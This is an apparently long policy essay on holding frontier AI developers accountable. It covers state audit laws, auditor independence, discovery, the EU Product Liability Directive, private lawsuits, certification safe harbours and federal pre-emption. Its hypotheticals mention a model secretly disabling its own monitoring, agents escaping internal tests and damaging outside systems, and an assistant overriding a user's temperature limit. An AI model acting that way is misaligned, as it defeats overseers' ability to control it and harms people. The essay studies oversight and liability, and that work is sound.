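The reward might still be unconstitutional for another reason. In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Mizelle, threw out a doctor's qui tam suit over Medicare billing. She reasoned that anyone who sues in the name of the United States exercises executive power and so must be appointed in the way the Constitution requires. Defenders of the suits reply that the first Congress passed similar laws, and that a whistleblower with a single case doesn't hold a public office. Several appeals courts have upheld qui tam suits, but three Supreme Court justices have said the Court should consider the question. A federal appeals court heard the Florida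 case in December 2025.

If the challenge succeeds, Congress could still copy the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. The Commission brings the cases itself and pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when their tips lead to sanctions above $1 million. This avoids the constitutional objection, but an informant can't sue on her own if the agency ignores her. States would have more freedom, because the appointments rule applies only to federal officers.

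### What auditors will see

Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028. According to Wilson Sonsini, developers must give auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may impose security and confidentiality rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists what the auditor must assess, including whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act, where it materially deviated and how good its internal controls are.

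The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. It must also send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Outsiders may not be able to get the redacted parts from the state, because Illinois exempted some of this material from its freedom of information law (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Even a redacted report could be useful. Suppose it showed that the developer had released two models without the tests its framework promised. A bank whose contract included a warranty of compliance could cancel it. A rival could compare the finding with the developer's advertising, and an insurer could raise the developer's premium. Illinois's bar on private suits wouldn't stop any of them. Cooley warns its clients that audit findings may become evidence in litigation.

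The findings would also matter outside Illinois. A developer that had ignored its framework there would probably also have broken SB 53, because the two laws differ mainly over audits (DLA Piper, 2026).

An annual audit is slow, though. If a developer skipped a test in February 2028, the public might not hear about it until 2029. The "substantially complied" standard also leaves the auditor a lot of discretion, and a company that promised very little in its framework could pass easily.

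California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. One of them, SB 813, creates an official designation for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies. It will be advised by working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies, so rivals can influence what these organisations look for.

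According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each organisation will send the state an annual report on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any company. If a developer is sued because its AI harmed someone, an audit that met the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, so the developer can show the jury a favourable audit but can't use it to end the case.

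The second law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of a company's compliance with California AI law. The signed text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor to give its client a report on the results, any deficiencies and any important evidence the auditor couldn't get. The client doesn't have to show anyone the report, but the auditor must keep it and the supporting documents for at least ten years, so a plaintiff could demand them long after the audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

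Outside evaluators may soon work inside AI laboratories. In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI progress, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could notice in a day what an annual auditor would find months later. But the evaluator might have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and a company that had made only a public pledge could ask them to leave after an awkward discovery. A large customer or insurer could make the arrangement harder to withdraw by writing it into a contract, which could also require the company to tell them immediately if the evaluator lost access.

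Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would start with government examiners instead. Its August 2026 plan for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have officials test models and inspect developers' practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. They would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers could later take over some of the compliance checks, but never the evaluation of the framework itself. Passing an examination wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits.

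| Arrangement | Who sees the detailed findings | What rivals and the public see |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer and state officials | A summary and a redacted report |
| Audit under California's AB 1405, from 2029 | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators and the developer | Whatever their agreement allows |
| ARI's proposal | Examiners and the federal regulator | Safety frameworks and test results for released models |

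Under any of these arrangements, customers and insurers would see no more than the public unless they negotiated for more access. Both can make seeing the full report a condition of doing business, perhaps with a promise of confidentiality, but competitors have no such bargaining power.

### Who chooses the auditor?

In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor, so it can look for the most lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Weil compares this kind of arrangement to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies could shop around for the agency most likely to approve the securities they issued.

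The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers. Weil also criticised an earlier version of SB 813 that would have shielded certified developers from liability, because he thought developers would then do only what earned the shield. The version that became law has no shield.

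There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

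ARI's plan includes several of these features. Developers would pay their fees into a fund that the regulator controls. In the final phase, each developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If the two verifiers disagreed significantly, the regulator would investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Verifiers would also rotate, and no developer could provide more than a set share of a verifier's revenue.

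A tight cap on the share of an audit firm's revenue that comes from any one developer may be hard to apply with so few developers. If a firm audited five of them and had no other business, at least one would have to provide 20% or more of its revenue. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which probably means letting audit firms depend a lot on individual developers in the early years.

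AB 1405 is less strict. An auditor can't review its own earlier work, or accept a fee if it has an interest, other than reasonable pay for the audit, that would impair its independence. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the developer in the past 12 months. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before working for the developer. The signed law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so an auditor could join the developer as soon as the audit ends.

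Weil doubts that licensing can fix the conflict, because a government that knew enough about AI to catch lenient verifiers would have much less need for them. He would rather have insurers do the checking. The Gujarat study suggests he is a little too pessimistic, because assigning the auditors and repeating some of their measurements is easier than designing the whole audit. But a second inspector can use the same instrument to check whether a pollution reading is correct, whereas two competent experts could honestly disagree about whether an AI developer's containment was adequate. A second audit would therefore be better at exposing leniency on clear duties than on open-ended ones.

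### Getting documents through a lawsuit

Discovery in an American lawsuit lets a plaintiff question the developer's employees under oath and seek documents from the developer and others, such as its auditor. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, for example, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

A plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before it can get the company's records. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, a complaint in federal court must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. A plaintiff who alleges fraud must also give details such as who made the false statement, when, and why it was false. When the breach is hidden, the plaintiff may need those same records to write an adequate complaint.

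A violation is much easier to allege when the developer has made a clear promise. A judge would probably dismiss a complaint that alleged only that a developer's testing was "inadequate". But suppose the developer had promised to have a named laboratory test each model before release, and the laboratory's director confirmed that she had never received the latest one. The plaintiff could put both facts in the complaint without having seen any internal documents.

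California's state courts don't apply the federal plausibility test, and plaintiffs there can often start asking for documents before the judge rules on the complaint. Nonprofits that want to learn what happened inside an AI lab therefore have another reason to sue in San Francisco Superior Court.

Even when a plaintiff wins access to a developer's documents, judges routinely issue protective orders that limit who can read trade secrets. If a rival sued over a false testing claim, its outside lawyers and experts might read the defendant's test logs while its own engineers could not. A second plaintiff would normally need the court's permission to use the same documents. The public might see them only at trial, and most cases settle before then.

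Companies can also ask lawyers to run their internal investigations, so that the findings are privileged and an opponent can't demand them. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege in their AI audits. The underlying facts, such as server logs, aren't privileged, but a plaintiff may have to pay experts to reconstruct what the investigators already know.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

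European courts have traditionally given plaintiffs less access to the other side's documents. The EU's new Product Liability Directive improves access for people injured by defective products, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

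If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during normal use.

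When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a woman in Munich buys an AI assistant in February 2027 to control her heating. One night it raises the water temperature above the limit she set. The water scalds her, and a burst pipe ruins her floor. The injury costs her €40,000, and the damage to her home costs her €15,000. A small German company sells the assistant, but it runs on a large American developer's model.

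1. **Choosing a defendant.** She can sue the German company. She can probably also sue the American developer as the maker of a defective component, although courts haven't yet decided how this applies to AI models.
2. **Making the claim plausible.** She presents her medical records, the heating system's log and complaints from two other users. She doesn't need to know what went wrong inside the model.
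3. **Asking for evidence.** She requests the developer's tests of whether the model obeys limits that users set. The judge orders disclosure of what is necessary and proportionate, and restricts who may read the trade secrets.
4. **Establishing the defect.** If the tests show that the model ignored such limits in 3% of runs, she has strong evidence. If the developer disobeys the order, the court presumes a defect and the developer has to prove that there wasn't one.
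5. **Linking the defect to the damage.** Scalding is a typical result of a heating controller that ignores its temperature limit, so the court presumes that the defect caused her injury.
6. **Answering the defence.** In most member states, the developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Its own test results would make that very hard to argue.

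She might have an easier case if the developer had also skipped an evaluation that the EU AI Act requires. But the Act's duties for the most capable models address large-scale dangers, and a judge could decide that they weren't meant to prevent one person's burns. Its duties for high-risk systems are closer to ordinary product safety rules, but they won't yet apply when she buys the assistant.

Only individuals can claim for their own losses under the Directive, so neither a rival that lost sales nor a company whose servers an AI agent attacked could use it. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. An insurer that has paid the woman's hospital bill can take over that part of her claim, and a consumer organisation may be able to sue for many people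 at once. The Directive doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only for its own experiments, because that model isn't on the market.

Under the Directive, therefore, evidence comes out only after a product has hurt someone. A large developer wouldn't worry about a €55,000 claim, but it might worry about the tests it had to disclose. Member states must also publish final appeal judgments under the Directive, so later claimants could learn from one person's case what to ask for.

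### What should stay secret?

Some of this evidence could be dangerous to disclose. If an incident report explained how an agent had escaped through an unfixed software flaw, a criminal could use the same flaw. The full record of a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons might include instructions for making one. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests because, it said, disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Test logs might also reveal trade secrets that would help a rival build a better model.

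These are good reasons to withhold details, but they don't justify hiding whether a company did what it promised. A customer can safely know that a named laboratory ran a test on 3 May and that the model failed, without seeing the questions. A developer could also publish an account of a security flaw after fixing it. When a company redacts a document under SB 53, it already has to keep the unredacted version for five years.

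Disclosure can also give developers a reason to record less. Suppose better monitoring would uncover ten extra incidents a year, and learning about each would save the developer $3 million by preventing later damage to its own systems. If each record carried a 20% chance of a lawsuit costing $20 million, the expected legal cost would be $4 million per incident. The developer would save $10 million a year by not improving its monitoring. The public would be worse off, because some of the undiscovered incidents could have harmed other people.

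Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about record-keeping. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that nuclear operators with thorough records of good governance can reduce their liability and get insurance more easily. They also argue that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have helped innovation by making liability less uncertain. This is plausible for developers whose records would show they were careful, but careless ones may be better off without records, so the law can't leave the choice to the company.

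Since 2005, a US federal law has let hospitals share analyses of their own mistakes with special safety organisations while keeping those analyses out of most lawsuits. A patient who sues can still get her medical records. A similar law for AI developers could protect an engineer's frank report on why an agent escaped, but not the logs of what the agent did. Plaintiffs would lose some of their most damaging evidence, but engineers might write more honest reports.

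ARI's plan would protect developers more narrowly. Regulators couldn't penalise a company merely for a truthful disclosure, and a company that corrected its own filing errors in good faith would also be protected. Knowingly false statements and missing records would still lead to penalties.

Lawmakers could clearly require developers to keep records, such as complete logs of every agent test for five years. An auditor could tell that a log was missing without judging whether the test was safe. Courts could also borrow from the EU's Directive and presume that a missing log would have supported the plaintiff, so that a developer would gain nothing by failing to keep it.

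## Should lawmakers let private parties sue over frontier AI duties?

A nonprofit can't sue under New York's or Illinois's frontier AI law, because both states ruled out private suits under those laws. Requiring courts to presume that a missing test log was unfavorable to the developer wouldn't change that. Legislators could add a private right of action or keep enforcement with officials. They could also protect developers from some lawsuits in return for outside certification.

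### What private suits would add

An attorney general has a limited staff and can come under political pressure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A state might enforce its AI laws less strictly to protect that funding, but a family suing a developer over a death would not have that incentive.

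Private suits are also harder for an industry to weaken by lobbying. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that an industry can influence one agency more easily than courts across many states. Tort law lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm, usually by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. It can also adapt quickly to new dangers, because a court can decide after an accident which precautions would have been reasonable, whereas a regulator has to update its rules before the harm occurs. The open-ended standard that allows this flexibility also makes results less predictable.

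Private suits could also compensate victims. If an attack that relied on an AI model killed a man, his widow would get nothing from a $1 million penalty paid to California, so she would need a claim of her own.

van der Merwe and colleagues still see tort law as a supplement, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. A victim of online theft may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone whose model it was. Most cases settle, so courts set few precedents, and a final judgment can take years.

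The political argument is somewhat weaker because the attorneys general of Florida and California, who belong to different parties, both sued OpenAI in 2026. But they relied on older consumer protection and nuisance laws, so nobody yet knows how willingly officials will enforce the new frontier statutes.

### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published the most ambitious recent proposal for private suits, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It is a model bill for legislators to copy, and would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause, no matter how careful the developers were. American courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas.

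The bill would apply if a frontier model caused any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering their injury. The attorney general could also seek penalties. If several frontier developers had worked on the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then split the damages according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Smaller companies that build on a model would be exempt, and a developer couldn't use a contract to make them cover its damages.

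The bill largely avoids the problem of hidden breaches. A victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer skipped a test or designed the model badly, so she wouldn't need the developer's test logs. She might still need its usage records to show that the attacker had used that model.

The bill also bars forced arbitration and liability waivers. This ban would work best as federal law, because a developer could argue under *Concepcion* that a state version couldn't override its arbitration clause. The clause wouldn't bind most victims of a catastrophe, though, because they would never have accepted the developer's terms.

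The main objection is that strict liability could discourage useful work. A developer pays for the harm its model does, but much of the benefit goes to customers and the public. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely than negligence to discourage such work. The bill's rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would be especially demanding. The developer would remain strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, even though it couldn't recall the copies.

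The bill's thresholds are also high. It would not cover an escaped agent that caused $900 million of damage without hurting anyone or disrupting critical infrastructure, and those who suffered the losses would have to rely on existing law. It also would not cover a late incident report that harmed nobody.

### The case for leaving enforcement to officials

A single enforcer can interpret a law consistently. For example, SB 53 requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. An attorney general could tell developers how she interprets that phrase and apply the same interpretation to all of them. In private suits, courts could interpret it differently, at least until a higher court settled the question. An official can also ignore trivial breaches, whereas private enforcers may pursue them for fees, as some have under Proposition 65. A rival might sue mainly to delay a competitor's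 product.

Officials can also handle secret information more safely. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, only government staff with a specific need could see developers' incident reports. If private plaintiffs could get those reports, a judge would have to decide in each case who else could read them.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first substantive rules for frontier AI, in whichever cases reached them. He thinks one bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China. Public enforcement reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an attorney general's suit also goes before a judge.

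Ball adds that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a small Chinese company, ran on models from Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. If it had injured someone, he thinks Anthropic would have been the easiest target, even if it had little to do with the harm. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but not for penalties that go to the state, which don't compensate victims.

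It's unclear which of these arguments persuaded the legislators who passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since the enforcement clauses don't give reasons. Ball was criticising SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He objected that it would have used negligence law to make developers responsible for what their customers did. Legislators do sometimes choose to let people sue over AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a pending bill in Congress on discrimination by algorithms that would let people sue when a company violates their rights.

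### Certification in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they let a private body check their safety practices. A government commission would license several such bodies. Each would publish technical standards for safety and security and audit its clients every year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use.

In return, a certified developer would get a safe harbour from tort claims over harm caused by other people misusing its model. Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company, because a technology with so many uses has too many possible misuses for its provider to pay for them all.

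Suppose a criminal used a certified model to write a program that wiped a hospital's records, costing the hospital $5 million. Under existing law, the hospital could argue that the developer had been careless in designing its safeguards. Under Ball's plan, the hospital would have to show that the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which would be hard without the developer's internal records. It could still sue the criminal, who might be abroad or have no money.

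The safe harbour wouldn't cover a model that escaped from the developer's own tests, and it wouldn't affect consumer protection statutes. So if OpenAI had been certified in July 2026, Hugging Face could still have sued over the break-in, and California could still have sued over misleading statements.

Ball also responds to the worry that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, all its clients would lose their protection, so a careful developer would avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if a certifier served three of the five leading developers, the commission might hesitate to punish all three for one company's failure. Ball admits the sanction is blunt. He also recognises that certifiers would need staff from the AI industry, who might own shares in the companies they checked. He suggests making them sell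 their shares or limiting how many such people a certifier could employ.

van der Merwe and colleagues share Weil's worry that developers would do no more than immunity required. Ball suggests some softer versions. The safe harbour could end at $500 million of property damage, for instance, or certification could create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The presumption seems the better choice, because victims could still win if they found strong evidence, and a developer that discovered a new danger would have a reason to act before its certifier demanded it.

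### Regulatory markets

Ball drew on an older proposal for compulsory private oversight. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and require them to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which would compete on price and methods. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

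Their main example is a commercial drone that attackers could trick by feeding false inputs to its AI. A government might require drone companies to keep the risk of such attacks below a set level. One private regulator might test each drone in a laboratory, while another might monitor its flights. If the second method worked better, companies could switch to it without waiting for a new law.

The basic design needn't restrict private lawsuits, because the law would require companies to join and so wouldn't have to offer them immunity as an incentive. But private regulators might try to please the companies that pay them, as auditors hired by developers might. Clark and Hadfield see warnings in the credit rating agencies and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They draw more hopeful lessons from private certification of medical devices and from the approved regulators that oversee lawyers in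 the United Kingdom.

A government could also pay the regulators, but some ways to pay them would fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two payment schemes. In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools, and AI companies see its decision before choosing how careful to be.

Suppose good tools for detecting unsafe behaviour cost $1 million a year, and the government pays the regulator $5 million for each unsafe company it catches. If the tools are good enough, the companies behave safely and the regulator never collects the bounty. The regulator then saves $1 million by letting the tools go out of date, and the companies can become careless again. Bova and colleagues found that paying regulators every year works better, unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have caught, in which case they aren't paid. The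 government would need its own experts to find out what the regulators had missed.

The same problem would affect private lawsuits. A law firm that earns money only by winning cases gains nothing from the breaches it deters. If it deterred every breach, it would have no cases to win and might stop monitoring developers. A watchdog group with steady donations wouldn't have this problem.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised a different objection to the FRONTIER Act's plan for licensed verifiers. It said the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft could expose trade secrets. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied that going without the verifiers would be riskier (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

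In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) restates a proposal that would turn customers into enforcers. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose what they knew about the risks. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work. A bank, for example, could check the register in seconds without seeing the developer's confidential disclosures. The government could stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. But if a developer used a model only for its own research, there would be no customers to check that it was registered.

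The three main proposals would affect private plaintiffs differently, depending on what had gone wrong.

| Event | Future of Life Institute bill | Ball's safe harbour | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to make a weapon that kills 200 people | Families can sue without proving carelessness | If the developer is certified, families must prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Families keep their existing claims |
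| Agents escape an internal test and do $50 million of damage to an online shop | No new claim, but the shop keeps its existing ones | The shop keeps its existing claims | The shop keeps its existing claims |
| A developer files an incident report late and nobody suffers harm | No new claim | No new claim | No new claim |

### Mixed designs and the 15-day incident report

Legislators could also allow private suits with restrictions. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is a difficult case for such suits because, although the rule is clear, outsiders can't see when a developer breaks it, and a late report rarely costs anyone money.

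Suppose a model secretly disables its own monitoring during internal work, and this counts as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The developer discovers it on 3 March and must report it by 18 March, but files the report on 2 May, 45 days late. A safety engineer mentions the discovery and filing dates in a retaliation lawsuit, and a watchdog group reads them in the court file.

A legislature could make the group give the developer and the attorney general 60 days' notice before suing, as the Clean Water Act does. If the report were still missing, the notice alone might get the developer to file it. But if filing within those 60 days also prevented the suit, a developer could hold back every embarrassing report until someone noticed. A chance to fix the breach would make more sense for an honest mistake, such as omitting the incident's date from a report.

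An official could also have the power to take over a private suit. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for public enforcers. A state attorney general must normally notify the US attorney general, who may join the case, before suing. If the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case on them stops while the federal one continues. A legislature could treat private suits the same way and let the official ask a judge to dismiss weak ones.

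Letting the state review private suits and take them over would work well for incident reports, because the state knows when each report arrived and could quickly tell a plaintiff who wrongly believed a report was late. But an official reluctant to enforce the law could take over a good case and then neglect it. To reduce this risk, the legislature could require the official to explain any dismissal to the judge, and let the plaintiff resume a case if the state takes it over but doesn't pursue it for six months.

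Another design would allow private suits only over duties that are clear and visible. People could then sue over a missing safety framework but not over a late incident report. California's consumer privacy law similarly lets people sue over certain data breaches but leaves officials to enforce most of its other duties.

A legislature could help the public check whether developers report on time, without publishing the reports, by having the state release each report's discovery and receipt dates three months after it arrives. In the example, "3 March" and "2 May" would show the breach without telling criminals how the model disabled its monitoring. The public still wouldn't know about reports that were never filed, and the developer would still supply the discovery date. The FRONTIER Act instead uses a 72-hour deadline with a "reasonable belief" test, as New York does. This makes it harder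 for a developer to delay a report by putting off its official conclusion, but the two sides could argue about how much evidence was enough.

Even with published dates, the group would need a reason to spend money on the case. The law could award the first successful plaintiff $10,000 for each day of delay, up to $1 million per incident. For a 45-day delay, the group would receive $450,000. With a 90% chance of winning, the claim would have an expected value of $405,000, more than the $300,000 that a case under a clear rule cost in the litigation model. The developer would pay only once per incident, so ten million subscribers couldn't each demand the same money.

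At this rate, nobody would sue for profit over a two-week delay, because the claim would be worth only $126,000. That would screen out some trivial cases, but a two-week delay could matter a great deal if an agent were still loose. A daily rate also gives the plaintiff a reason to keep quiet while the amount grows. $450,000 wouldn't deter a large developer, so the payment would work better as a reward for finding the breach, on top of a larger public penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day delay could cost a developer up to $45 million, because each day counts as a separate violation.

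The last option would use the breach as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a company breaks a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm it caused, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence. Treating it as conclusive is called "negligence per se". In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

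Suppose the same model disrupted a hospital's computers on 10 April, injuring a patient. She would have to show that the reporting duty was meant to protect people like her from this kind of harm, and that the late report caused her injury. If the developer had reported on 18 March, the state would have had 23 days to read the report, recognise the danger and persuade the developer to act. The patient would struggle to prove that all of this would have happened in time.

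Negligence per se would be much more useful for a duty whose breach leads directly to the harm. If the developer's framework promised to isolate the model from outside networks, and the model reached the hospital because the developer failed to isolate it, the patient could easily connect the broken promise to her injury. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so she could argue that breaking the promise also violated the statute.

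In New York and Illinois, a developer would probably object that the legislature had ruled out private suits. The patient could answer that she was using the statute only as evidence in a negligence suit, which both Acts still allow. Legislators could settle this by adding one sentence that permits such use. This would be a fairly cautious reform, because only people who had suffered harm could use it.

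### Where federal pre-emption stands

Congress could pre-empt, or override, any of these designs that a state adopted, but as of the start of December 2026 it had not pre-empted state laws on frontier AI. The Senate had earlier rejected a broad pre-emption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

In March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast.

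The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the bill's original version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general would enforce the federal duties instead.

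The original bill would preserve generally applicable laws, so people could still sue for negligence or under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). But a UCL claim over an "unlawful" practice must rest on a violation of another law. If SB 53's reporting duty disappeared, a plaintiff could try to base the claim on the federal reporting duty, and the developer would argue that Congress had left enforcement to officials.

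Technology companies have lobbied for one national standard to avoid following a different law in each state. Unions and some safety groups oppose giving up state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called an earlier draft "a generational mistake" because it would have restricted state lawmakers while AI changed quickly (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

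Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in November 2026. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Obernolte had hoped for a vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take office in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

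Under the new approach, someone would have to decide whether a state law was stricter than the federal one. Suppose California kept its 15-day deadline and let private parties sue over it, while the federal law set a 72-hour deadline that only officials could enforce. California's deadline would be weaker, but its enforcement would arguably be stronger. A developer would have good reason to ask a court to strike down both California's deadline and the right to sue over it.
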